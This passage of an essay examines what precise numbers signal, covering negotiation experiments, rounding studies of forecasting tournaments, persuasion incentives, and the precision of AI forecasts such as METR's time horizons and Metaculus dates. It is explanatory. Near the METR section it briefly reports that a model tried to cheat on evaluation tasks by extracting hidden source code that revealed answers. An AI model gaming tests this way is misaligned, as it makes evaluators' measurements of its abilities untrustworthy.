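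In a preregistered experiment, 1,809 people made offers for three apartments priced at about $150,000, $250,000 and $350,000. The asking prices were either round or precise, and the precise ones were $200 above or below the round ones. Some people read that buyers usually offered less than the asking price, and others read that buyers usually offered more.

| | Average offer after a round price | Average offers after a precise price |
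|---|---|---|
| Buyers usually offer less | $209,313 | $216,527 and $217,363 |
| Buyers usually offer more | $256,582 | $250,663 and $252,780 |

Precise prices led to offers closer to the asking price, which helped sellers when buyers were bidding below it and hurt them when buyers were bidding above it. The seller's firmness can't easily explain the second result, so it probably isn't the whole reason people stay close to precise offers.

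Leib and colleagues think people make closer offers because a precise price makes them use a finer scale. Offers were more precise after precise prices, and this statistically accounted for part of the effect. But offers would also be closer if a precise price made the seller seem more competent, since a buyer who thinks the seller knows what the apartment is worth has a reason not to stray far from the price in either direction. The experiment didn't measure how competent the seller seemed, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

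Leib and colleagues also studied home sales in Amsterdam in 2017, when 71 percent of homes sold for more than the asking price. Among those homes, each extra zero at the end of the asking price was associated with a selling price about 0.6 percent higher, or roughly €2,100 for an average home. They report that the effect reversed for homes that sold below the asking price, but their estimates imply that it was close to zero. They advise caution about that comparison because fewer homes sold below the asking price, and those homes were more expensive.

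### Knowing that precision is a tactic

In Thorsteinson's first study, warning people that an employer used precise offers to discourage haggling made no difference to how much they asked for, even though it gave them good reason to ignore the precision. The warning was vague, so he made it stronger in the second study. One group only suspected the tactic, while another heard from a friend at the company that it trained its interviewers to use it.

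| Offer and warning | Average salary requested |
|---|---|
| $40,000 | $52,393 |
| $39,982, no warning | $46,469 |
| $39,982, applicant suspects a tactic | $45,094 |
| $39,982, friend confirms the tactic | $44,278 |

The applicants who knew most about the tactic asked for the least, although the differences among the three precise groups were not statistically significant. In the third study, applicants knew that they currently earned $49,000 and received an offer of $50,000 or $49,982. The precise offer had a much smaller effect, about $1,000, presumably because their current salary gave them another figure to go by. Warning applicants about the tactic still didn't significantly weaken the effect.

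This seems hard to reconcile with Zhang and Schwarz's finding that the unit made no difference when a company was dishonest. If distrust can remove the effect, knowing that someone is using precision to manipulate you should remove it too.

One difference is that a power company's promise to restore electricity in "96 hours" is useful only as information, while a salary offer of $39,982 is also what the employer is prepared to pay. A customer who thinks the company is lying can ignore the promise. But the salary offer still stands even if the interviewer chose the digits to manipulate the applicant, who has to decide how much more to ask for and may judge what is reasonable from the offer.

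The warning may also have given applicants little reason to distrust the employer. Thorsteinson suggests that people may see precise offers as an acceptable bargaining tactic, like opening with less than you are willing to pay. That is much milder than falsifying financial reports, as Zhang and Schwarz's dishonest company had done. Applicants also learned from the warning that the company wanted to keep requests low, which may have made some of them more cautious.

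The pattern fits the fairness and mental-steps explanations better than the competence one, because the first two don't require people to believe that the digits reflect research. Kimbrough, Porter and Schneider (2020) report further evidence for this in *Reference Dependent Prices*. When they added real money to a hypothetical negotiation, precise offers still had an effect, but not a robust one. They didn't find the effect in a bargaining game where a precise offer could have worked as a signal. It returned when a random device generated the opening offers, even though random digits can't show that anyone is well informed. They conclude that an opening offer changes which counteroffers seem acceptable, whatever people think of its source.

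That result conflicts with Zhang and Schwarz's finding that precision has no effect when a computer generates a price. The conflict may arise because the tasks differed. Zhang and Schwarz's participants were estimating a fact, so they needed to know whether the number came from someone who knew the answer. In bargaining, people respond to an offer, and its digits may influence them regardless of who or what made it. But this can't fully explain the conflict, because estate agents and car salespeople were also considering offers and still responded less favorably to sellers who seemed incompetent.

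A forecast is a claim about the world, so a listener who hears "37 percent" is more like the customer waiting for power to be restored than the job applicant in a negotiation. If so, doubts about a forecaster's honesty should weaken the effect of her precision more than they would in a negotiation. A direct test would keep the speaker and the figure the same, but vary whether the speaker is presented as honest and whether the figure is an estimate or an offer.

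### Precision that does not suit the subject

In 1995 the psychologists David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten proposed that people want the precision of a statement to match the kind of uncertainty it describes. A surveyor can give a mountain's height to the nearest metre because it can be measured. A forecaster can't measure the chance of a new law in the same way, so if she puts it at 37.2 percent, listeners may think she is claiming more than anyone could know.

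This idea could explain why experts turned against very precise prices, since nobody can know what a house is worth to the cent. But amateurs in the same experiments didn't object, so people probably need to know how much precision a subject allows before they notice when someone exceeds it. The mock cancer calculator became only slightly less believable when it added decimals, which is at most consistent with a mild objection among ordinary people.

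Whether people accept a very precise number also depends on custom. Loschelder and colleagues suggest that very precise offers may not backfire in negotiations over stocks, where such numbers are normal. They didn't test this, but if they are right, the same number of digits could look professional in one field and naive in another. The scale account doesn't explain this difference, because a number has the same digits in both fields.

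A stated reason can make a precise number more acceptable without justifying its precision. The car's seller mentioned inspections, a scratch and long journeys, none of which explains why the price should be €27,837.63 rather than €27,800. Loschelder and colleagues don't know whether an unconvincing reason would have worked as well.

Even a good reason may support fewer digits than it seems to. A forecaster might say a bill has a 37 percent chance of passing because 111 of 300 similar bills passed. But if those 300 are a random sample of bills like hers, the margin of error is about plus or minus 5.5 percentage points, too large to distinguish 37 percent from 40. Her explanation is useful because it shows listeners that she didn't invent the figure, but it may also lead them to think the figure is more exact than it is.

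### When a precise speaker turns out to be wrong

A precise speaker has more credibility to lose. In the earlier example with invented rates, 60 informed speakers and 10 uninformed ones gave precise figures. Suppose 10 percent of informed speakers and 60 percent of uninformed ones turn out to be badly wrong, whether their figures were precise or round. Then 6 informed and 6 uninformed speakers who gave precise figures would be wrong, so a bad error lowers the chance that a precise speaker is informed from 86 percent to 50 percent. For a speaker who gave a round figure, the chance drops from 31 percent to 7 percent.

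The precise speaker loses more credibility but still ends up more credible. She would lose that advantage if listeners judged the same error more harshly because she had been precise. They might, because an exact figure leaves her less room for error, as it did for the friend who promised to arrive in 115 minutes. Listeners might also decide that she had pretended to know more than she did, and trust her less on other subjects. Both reactions follow from the competence account. The scale account is about how people adjust from a number, so it doesn't predict any loss of trust.

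Experiments on probability forecasts give some reason to doubt that forecasters always lose more credibility for using numbers. Jenkins, Harris and Lark found that forecasters who gave an event a 20 percent chance kept more credibility when it happened than those who called it "unlikely". But they compared a round number with a word, so their results don't show how saying 37 percent instead of 40 affects a forecaster's credibility.

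The difference between 37 and 40 percent is also hard to check. If the bill passes, both forecasts look too low, and if it fails, both forecasters can say that they thought failure more likely. To tell reliably whether the true rate was 37 or 40 percent, a listener would need to see the outcomes of roughly a thousand similar bills. A seller who asks too exact a price may find out within days that nobody wants to negotiate, but a forecaster can give overly exact numbers for years without learning whether the extra digits made the forecasts more accurate.

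## Do people who give precise numbers know more?

Listeners who trust precise speakers more are assuming that people tend to give more precise numbers when they know more. Researchers can test this by asking questions with known answers and checking whether more precise answers are closer to the truth. The result depends on whether they compare one person's answers to different questions or answers from different people.

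In *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011) had 40 people in Adelaide read 40 facts, each containing a four-digit number that did not end in zero. The participants then tried to recall 20 of the numbers and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. About half of the answers ended in zero, so people who couldn't remember a number exactly often rounded it.

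For each participant, Welsh and colleagues calculated rank correlations between precision and both accuracy and confidence. A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the answers in the same order, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.42 between precision and confidence, but only 0.22 between precision and accuracy. Roughly converted, 0.22 means that the more precise of two answers from the same person would be closer to the truth about 57 percent of the time. Precision was therefore a weak clue to accuracy, but people's own confidence ratings were hardly better, with a correlation of 0.27 with accuracy.

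Seven of the 40 participants never rounded. Their answers were off by 23 percent on average, compared with 13 percent for everyone else, and they were slightly less confident. They seem to have filled in the last digits roughly at random when they were unsure. In pilot studies, some people typed runs of neighboring keys, such as 123. Seven people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but anyone who chose advisers from this group for their precise answers would have chosen the less accurate people.

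### Precise answers and precise people

Schul and Yaniv (1997), in *Inferring accuracy for judges and items*, found a similar split in five experiments where people answered general-knowledge questions with ranges. When a question drew narrower ranges on average, more of those ranges contained the right answer. But when people gave narrower ranges than others did, their ranges contained the right answer less often.

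Both results make sense if people differ in how wide a range they like to give as well as in what they know. Suppose two people know equally much about the history of technology, and their best guesses at dates are typically eight years off. If one allows ten years either side of her guess and the other allows five, her ranges will usually contain the right date and his usually won't. But both would give a narrower range for the first moon landing than for the first stirrup, and be more likely to get the moon landing right.

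This doesn't show that precise people know less. The true answer is more likely to fall outside a narrow range, so someone who gives narrow ranges can be wrong more often even if her guesses are closer to the truth. A listener who hears a single precise figure from a stranger can't tell whether she knows the subject well or is always that precise. A colleague who has heard her say "about 40" and "maybe 60" before learns more when she says 37.

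### Choosing between accurate and informative answers

Vague answers are of little use, which gives people a reason to be more precise than they can justify. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) describes a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. A coarse answer is more likely to be right, but it tells the listener less. In three studies, people ranked estimates from best to worst, and their rankings fitted a model that adds the two considerations together.

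The model measures accuracy relative to the precision that the speaker claimed:

normalized error = |*t* − *m*| / *g*

Here *t* is the true value, *m* is the middle of the stated range and *g* is its width. In 1987 the United Nations had 159 members. The midpoint of an estimate of 120 to 140 is 29 away from the true value, and the range is 20 wide, so the normalized error is about 1.5. An estimate of 130 to 132 misses by almost the same amount, but its normalized error is 14 because the range is only 2 wide.

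If people cared only about this kind of accuracy, they would always prefer very wide ranges. The model therefore includes a penalty that grows with width. As in the earlier experiment with estimates in billions of dollars, most people preferred a narrow range that just missed the answer over a wide one that contained it. When people knew the answer was 159, 90 percent of them chose "140 to 150" over "50 to 300".

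Speakers appear to make the same trade-off. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), 44 students answered 42 general-knowledge questions as if a friend had asked them in casual conversation. They could choose how precisely to answer each question. For example, they could date the first transatlantic flight to a century, a half-century, a decade, a five-year period or a single year. The table compares how often they were right when they chose each level of precision with how often they would have been right if they had used that level for every question.

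| Precision chosen (for a date) | Right when people chose it | Right if they had always used it |
|---|---|---|
| Century | 51% | 67% |
| Half-century | 37% | 43% |
| Decade | 46% | 24% |
| Five years | 55% | 13% |
| Exact year | 56% | 5% |

This is good evidence that listeners are right to infer knowledge from precision. When people gave the most precise kind of answer, they were right 56 percent of the time. If they had answered every question that precisely, they would have been right only 5 percent of the time. They evidently saved their most precise answers for questions they knew something about. But a listener who treated those answers as certain would still have been wrong 44 percent of the time.

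In another of the 1997 studies, researchers asked 43 people for ranges they were 95 percent sure contained the answer. Only 43 percent of the ranges did. To reach 95 percent, a typical participant would have had to make the ranges about 17 times as wide. The ranges were not significantly wider than those of the students answering a friend, so both groups may have been trying to give a useful answer, whatever their instructions. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author make a similar argument against treating narrow ranges as proof of overconfidence.

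Rounding explains a little of the shortfall. Welsh and colleagues reanalyzed ranges from 123 petroleum professionals, who were meant to be 80 percent sure of them. Only 42 percent of the ranges contained the true value. When they applied the half-step convention to round endpoints, so that "100 to 500" became 50 to 550, the share rose to 51 percent. Wider ranges were almost certain to capture more true values, but the size of the increase suggests that some apparent overconfidence comes from reading people's round numbers too exactly.

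Still, people can be precise without being sure. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, describe how people can protect their accuracy by giving less precise answers when their memory is uncertain. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people often fail to do this when they know very little. An answer vague enough to be safe would then be too vague to be useful, and people often gave a more precise answer than their own confidence supported, even though they could be as vague as they liked. Being allowed to say "don't know" gave them a way to avoid this.

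A forecaster may face the same problem. Suppose she knows only that a bill has somewhere between a 10 and 80 percent chance of passing. Saying so would be honest but would make her seem useless. People asked to comment are rarely offered "don't know" as an answer, so she may say 37 percent instead.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

These studies used facts that people might partly remember, whereas the chance that a bill will pass has to be estimated. The main test on probabilities is *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018). It covers foreign policy, where many analysts avoid numbers because they think world politics is too complex for precise figures to be meaningful. Vague wording can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30 percent, but they told President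 Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he found encouraging.

The data came from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They could give any probability, but about half of their forecasts were multiples of 10% and another quarter were other multiples of 5%.

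Friedman and colleagues scored the original forecasts using the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. They then divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into equal bins, rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its bin and rescored them. With seven bins, a forecast of 37 percent falls between 28.6 and 42.9 and becomes 35.7. With three bins it becomes 50, and with two it becomes 25. If the extra detail in the original forecasts is worthless, rounding should not worsen the scores. It could even improve them by making overly extreme forecasts more moderate.

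Each number of bins matches a way intelligence analysts express uncertainty. Seven bins correspond to phrases such as "likely" and "very unlikely", three to low, moderate and high confidence, and two to verbs such as "we judge", which convey little more than that something is probably true. Friedman and colleagues also tested the official 2015 definitions of the seven phrases, which use narrower bins near 0 and 100 percent. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score across questions, with the median in brackets. Higher scores are worse.

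| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Two bins | Three bins | Seven equal bins | Seven official bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 31.4% (22.1%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.7% (0.9%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 15.0% (9.9%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.6%) |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 48.6% (30.1%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 0.8% (0.9%) |
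| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 562.0% (141.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

Rounding made every group's forecasts worse, so the detail it removed contained information. The forecasts of the superforecasters, the top 2 percent of performers in each year, worsened the most. Their Brier scores rose by very large percentages partly because their original scores were so low. If someone gives an event a 2 percent chance and it doesn't happen, her Brier score is 0.0004. Moving her forecast to 25 percent raises the score to 0.0625, 156 times as high, although many decisions would be the same with either forecast.

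The damage also depended on how extreme the forecast was. The next table uses seven equal bins and combines each probability with its mirror image, since a 10 percent chance that something happens is a 90 percent chance that it doesn't.

| Original forecast | Increase for everyone | Increase for superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0–14% or 86–100% | 3.4% (−0.5%) | 85.8% (32.2%) |
| 15–28% or 72–85% | 4.3% (3.7%) | 16.2% (12.1%) |
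| 29–42% or 57–71% | 2.3% (2.2%) | 7.0% (4.1%) |
| 43–56% | 1.3% (1.1%) | 1.8% (1.0%) |

Superforecasters lost the most accuracy when the researchers rounded their forecasts of very unlikely or very likely events. For forecasters as a whole, rounding these extreme forecasts slightly improved the score on the typical question. Many people who said 1 percent would have done no worse by saying 7 percent. A very small probability is therefore usefully precise when the forecaster has an excellent record, but may just be overconfident otherwise.

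### How fine were the forecasters' distinctions?

The bins in these tests are at least five points wide and usually much wider, so the results can't show whether 37 percent is better than 40. Friedman and colleagues came closer to an answer by finding the smallest number of bins at which rounding no longer made a forecaster's typical score significantly worse. Superforecasters needed 11.3 bins on average, each about nine percentage points wide, while other forecasters needed only about four. Even for superforecasters, then, the study shows a meaningful difference between 37 and 50 percent but doesn't establish one between 37 and 40.

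These figures probably understate how finely forecasters can distinguish probabilities, because the method counts a distinction only if the data are good enough to detect it. That may be partly why people who had answered more questions seemed able to use more bins.

The most direct evidence comes from Friedman and colleagues, who compared individual forecasters. They expected those who often avoided multiples of ten to lose more accuracy when their forecasts were rounded, because the extra digits should have held more information. They found no sign of this after controlling for forecasting skill and several other factors. The result was similar when they used avoidance of multiples of five as the measure instead.

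So once a forecaster's accuracy was known, her tendency to use numbers such as 37 gave no further information about how finely she distinguished between probabilities. It might still be informative to a listener who doesn't know her record, because the comparison doesn't show whether people who use such numbers are more accurate in general.

However, forecasters randomly assigned to an hour of training on topics such as base rates and common biases could use about 0.6 more bins than those who received none. Working in a team had a slightly smaller benefit. Education and numeracy made no significant difference once the researchers had accounted for skill, so a listener would learn more from a forecaster's past scores than from their education or how many decimal places they use.

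### What rounding costs

Rounding can destroy real information and still barely change a Brier score. Suppose the right probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*. The event happens with probability *p*, giving her a score of (1 − *q*)², and otherwise her score is *q*². Her expected score is therefore

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²

She can't avoid the first part, because it comes from the uncertainty of the event. The second part is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. If the right probability is 37 percent and she says 40, the penalty is 0.03², or 0.0009. The first part is 0.2331, so rounding makes her expected score only 0.4 percent worse.

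The same formula gives the average penalty for rounding a whole set of forecasts, which is *w*²/12 if they are spread evenly across bins of width *w*. An ideal forecaster whose probabilities are all exactly right and spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent would have an average score of about 0.167. Rounding her forecasts to seven bins would make that score 1 percent worse, three bins 5.6 percent worse, and two bins 12.5 percent worse. Rounding to the nearest 10 percent would make it only 0.5 percent worse.

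The small losses for seven bins in the tournament are therefore not evidence that the detail was mostly noise. The Brier score penalizes small errors so lightly that even someone whose every digit was meaningful would have lost very little by rounding, so it can't settle whether people should say 37 or 40.

The Brier score penalizes rounding especially lightly when events are rare. If the right probability is 0.38 percent and a forecaster rounds it to 1 percent, she overstates the risk by a factor of 2.6. Yet the penalty is only 0.0062², or about 0.00004, which is much smaller than the penalty for rounding 37 percent to 40 percent.

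A logarithmic score captures this better. The forecaster's score is −ln of the probability she gave to whatever happened, so the penalty depends on the ratio between the right probability and the stated one:

expected penalty = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

The table compares the two cases, and adds the fair price of insuring something worth $1 million against the event.

| | 37% rounded to 40% | 0.38% rounded to 1% |
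|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier penalty | 0.0009 | 0.00004 |
| Expected logarithmic penalty | 0.0019 | 0.0025 |
| Fair price of insurance | $370,000 becomes $400,000 | $3,800 becomes $10,000 |

Rounding the small risk is about 23 times less serious than rounding the large one by the Brier score, but slightly more serious by the logarithmic score. The difference could matter in practice. In the insurance example, an owner who believed the rounded small risk would pay $9,000 for protection worth $3,800, while rounding 37 percent to 40 percent would raise the price he was willing to pay by only 8 percent.

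Rounding down is even worse under the logarithmic rule. If the forecaster rounds 0.38 percent to zero and the event happens, her penalty is infinite, whereas the expected Brier penalty for this rounding is only about 0.00001. When Friedman and colleagues repeated their analysis with logarithmic scores, they had to change forecasts of 0 and 100 percent, which made up 19 percent of the data, to 1 and 99. Rounding the most extreme forecasts still made superforecasters' scores much worse, but it improved the typical score across all forecasters by 7.5 percent.

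All this assumes that 0.38 percent is right, which is about as hard to confirm as the difference between 37 and 40 percent. So the digits of a small probability can matter a great deal to a decision even when nobody can check whether the forecaster had good reason to give them.

### Adding noise to forecasts

niplav (2023), in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes another way to find out how many digits are meaningful. It imagines a forecaster called Omar who says things like "24.566%", although events he rates at 5 percent happen about as often as those he rates at 15. Most of his digits are noise, so changing them should do no harm. The method is to add random errors to a set of forecasts and see how large they can be before the scores get noticeably worse.

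niplav prefers this to rounding for two reasons. Rounding can improve a forecast by luck, as when 75 percent becomes 77 and the event happens. Heavy rounding can also push every forecast to 50 percent, which helps people who do worse than chance. The first problem matters mainly in small data sets, since lucky and unlucky changes tend to cancel out in a set as large as the Good Judgment Project's.

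The method also replaces probabilities with log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Equal bins treat the gap between 51 and 55 percent like the gap between 96 and 99.99999 percent, but in log-odds the first gap is 0.16 and the second is about 13. This fits the idea that moving from a small risk to an almost negligible one is a large change.

For each set of forecasts, niplav increased the range of the random errors until the average logarithmic score was worse by 0.01. A narrower range at that point is meant to indicate more precise forecasts. The range was 1.50 for the Good Judgment Project's surveys and 1.28 for its prediction markets, where participants bet on outcomes. It was 1.19 for the forecasting website Metaculus and 1.32 for PredictionBook, another forecasting website. An error range of 1.2 can turn a forecast of 37 percent into anything from 24 to 52 percent.

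The cutoff of 0.01 is arbitrary and quite lenient, so this result doesn't show that the digits hardly matter. A perfect forecaster would say 37 percent only when 37 is exactly right. By the formula for the logarithmic penalty, random errors that turned her 37 percent into anything from about 26 to 49 percent would raise her average penalty by only 0.01. Her result would be about 1.0, close to the figure for Metaculus. We therefore can't use the method to tell her from someone whose digits are partly noise unless we know how a perfect forecaster would score on the same questions. niplav suggests such a comparison as a possible improvement.

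### Forecasts without quick feedback

Tournament participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues found broadly similar results for shorter and longer forecasts within their data, but they say the data can't show whether precision helps with forecasts several years ahead. The agency also worded its questions so that everyone could agree on the outcome afterward, which is harder for a broad claim about the distant future.

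Quick answers also let people learn from their mistakes. A participant who kept giving a 10 percent chance to things that happened a third of the time could notice within months and adjust. Someone who forecasts events decades away, as many people do about AI, may never get that chance. The superforecasters' ability to use 11 bins may therefore depend on conditions that long-range forecasters don't have.

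Slow feedback could also encourage people to give more digits than they can justify. Yaniv and Foster point out that speakers get credit for an informative answer immediately, but get credit for an accurate one only once the truth is known. If a question closes in 2050, a forecaster who says 37 percent today can seem knowledgeable for a quarter of a century before anyone can check her answer.

The study has other limitations. Its participants were volunteers who enjoyed forecasting enough to do it repeatedly. It compared their forecasts with rounded versions of the same forecasts, which measures how much accuracy they would have lost by being vaguer. Because all of them had to use numbers, the study can't show whether people who choose to give numbers know more than people who choose words.

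### When speakers want to persuade

A speaker's choice between a number and a word may reveal more about her motives than about her knowledge. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, tested this in two preregistered experiments where the speakers knew the truth. In the first, 500 senders saw what share of the balls in a box was red, and 500 receivers estimated that share from a sender's message. Some senders earned a bonus if the receiver's estimate was accurate, and others if it was high or low.

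About half of the senders wrote one message with a number, such as "66 percent", and another with one of 13 words or phrases, such as "probable", then chose which they would rather send. Senders paid for accuracy chose the message without a number 14 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for those paid to push the estimate up and 40 percent for those paid to push it down.

Thaler and colleagues think words appeal to people who want to mislead without telling an outright lie. If the true figure is 57 percent, "66 percent" is false, but "probable" is defensible even if the receiver takes it to mean 66. To compare words with numbers, the researchers asked participants what number each word suggested. Consistent with their explanation, when senders had a reason to persuade, about half of their words were more than three points off in the sender's favor, compared with about 26 percent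 of their numbers.

The other senders chose between a single number and a range ten points wide. Of those paid for accuracy, 22 percent preferred the range, compared with just over half of those paid to persuade. Since the range was still numerical, this suggests that words appealed to senders because they were imprecise. This choice is also the closest in the experiment to the choice between 37 and 40, although a range is more openly vague than a round number.

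If half of all speakers wanted to persuade, and speakers behaved like these senders, hearing a number would lower the chance that a speaker wanted to persuade from 50 percent to about 42, while hearing a word would raise it to about 73. In practice, a word would be a weaker warning, because people outside the experiment have many innocent reasons for using words.

In the second experiment, Thaler and colleagues asked 145 social scientists to describe the results of published studies to government policymakers. Of those paid for accuracy, 13 percent preferred words to numbers. An incentive to make the effect sound large raised that share by 29 percentage points. It also led researchers to overstate the numerical results by 13 percent on average, so some experts were willing to exaggerate numbers too.

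Receivers were poor at correcting for senders' incentives. In the first experiment, their estimates were off by an average of 2.5 points when senders paid for accuracy gave numbers. The average error was 12.9 points when senders paid to persuade gave numbers, and 26.1 points when those senders used words. Telling receivers about the sender's incentive made little difference. They would have done better to trust numbers more than words, but also to discount numbers from anyone with a reason to exaggerate.

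These senders gained by changing what people believed about the balls or the research. A forecaster may instead want people to believe that she is an expert. That could give her the opposite incentive, to say "37 percent" rather than "unlikely," because the number might make her sound as if she had a model. The experiment gave nobody a reason to seem knowledgeable, so it can't show how often people add digits for that purpose.

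## Where do the digits in AI forecasts come from?

Most digits in published AI forecasts come from a fitted curve, an average, a simulation or a count of survey answers, and the publisher didn't round the result. They don't reflect a deliberate choice to say 37 percent instead of 40, which listeners would take as a sign of confidence and expertise. The digits can still be informative, but how much depends on the procedure that produced them.

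When a figure comes with a 95 percent interval, readers can compare that interval with the one the figure's digits imply under the half-step convention. If the implied interval is much narrower, the figure is stated more precisely than the data support.

### Fitting a curve to test results

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in January 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The model itself usually takes much less time.

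To measure it, METR uses 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a human completion time, which comes from paid professionals where possible and from an expert's estimate otherwise. The model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. A computer searches for the *h* and *β* that fit the results best, and it can print *h* to any number of decimal places.

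METR gives a 95 percent interval of 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5, so the upper end is 4.3 times the lower. The table shows the check applied to four ways of writing the estimate.

| Stated figure | Implied interval (minutes) | METR's interval is wider by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 320 minutes, to the minute | 319.5 to 320.5 | 559 |
| 320 minutes, to the nearest ten | 315 to 325 | 56 |
| 5 hours, to the nearest hour | 270 to 330 | 9 |
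| 300 minutes, to the nearest hundred | 250 to 350 | 6 |

Neighboring entries in METR's list include 214 and 101, so METR evidently reports times to the minute and the first row applies. But even one significant figure is too precise for the data, which support something like "between three and twelve hours".

In a January note for METR (2026), one of the original research's main authors agrees that time horizon is not precise, and has no idea whether the true value for Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR's estimate at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, based on an older and smaller set of tasks. Switching to the new set raised that estimate by only 11 percent, but it raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered one GPT-4 version's from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, changing the first digit in both cases.

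The interval is so wide mainly because there are few long tasks. METR calculates it by repeating the analysis on random resamples of the tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and humans had completed just five of those under timed conditions.

Choices in the analysis add uncertainty that the interval doesn't include. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made the fitted curves slightly too shallow, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent cut would reduce 320 minutes to 256. METR (2026) then tried other defensible choices on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

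| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Treating every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Using only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row is odd because the model's horizon shrinks when it is credited with more successes than it had. Under the formula, success on very short tasks should be nearly certain. When a model fails a few of them, the best-fitting curve becomes shallower and falls to 50 percent at a longer task length. A few failures on easy tasks can therefore add hours to the estimate.

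Most of these alternatives fall within METR's 95 percent interval, and the correction for errors in human times is very uncertain. Even so, the alternatives are a good reason to ignore the 59 minutes in "11 hours 59 minutes".

I don't think this means METR should publish "300 minutes". METR prints the interval beside the estimate, so readers don't have to infer the uncertainty from the digits. Rounding the estimate would also add error to any further calculation that uses it. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the separate intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, according to the January note, it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent ahead of the last one.

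### How fast the horizon doubles

METR's January table also gives a doubling time of 88.6 days for models released since 2024, stated to a tenth of a day, or about two and a half hours. METR gives no interval for this figure. Its doubling time since 2023 is 130.8 days, with an interval of 107 to 161, which supports little more precision than "about four months".

The starting year matters more than any of the digits. The doubling time is about 196 days when measured from 2019, more than twice the figure since 2024. The set of tasks also matters, because the old set gave 108.9 days for the period since 2024.

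Doubling times are nonetheless more robust than the horizons. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

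Small differences in these inputs become large ones when someone extrapolates. Getting from 320 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes just under five doublings, which is 440 days at 88.6 days per doubling, 650 days at 130.8, and more than 970 days at 196. If the doubling time is 88.6 days but the true starting point is 170 minutes, it takes 521 days; if the starting point is 729 minutes, it takes 335. A forecaster could turn any of these results into a specific date.

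The horizon is harder to measure for the newest models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that gave away the answer. An evaluator has to decide whether to count such an attempt as a success, count it as a failure or exclude it, and reporting the result with more digits doesn't make that decision matter less.

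In November, METR released a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of such tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. "About a work week" is much closer to the precision this kind of data can support than a figure in minutes.

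### How rough guesses become a calendar day

Users of the forecasting website Metaculus predict when the first "weakly general" AI system, defined as one that passes a specified set of tests, will arrive. In August 2025 the median forecast was 19 April 2027. By November 2025 it was 10 November 2027, and by July 2026 it was 23 August 2028.

Probably nobody on the site thinks 23 August is more likely than 22 August. Each forecaster spreads probability over a range of dates, usually by adjusting a curve on the screen, instead of typing in a single date. The site averages the curves, giving recent forecasts more weight, and reports the date by which the combined probability reaches 50 percent.

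Suppose three people make rough forecasts and the site weights them equally. Ann thinks the system will arrive between the start of 2027 and the start of 2029, Ben says between 2028 and 2032, and Carla between 2029 and 2039. Each spreads the probability evenly over the range. For a date *x* in 2029 or later but before 2032, the combined probability that the system has arrived is

[1 + (*x* − 2028)/4 + (*x* − 2029)/10] / 3

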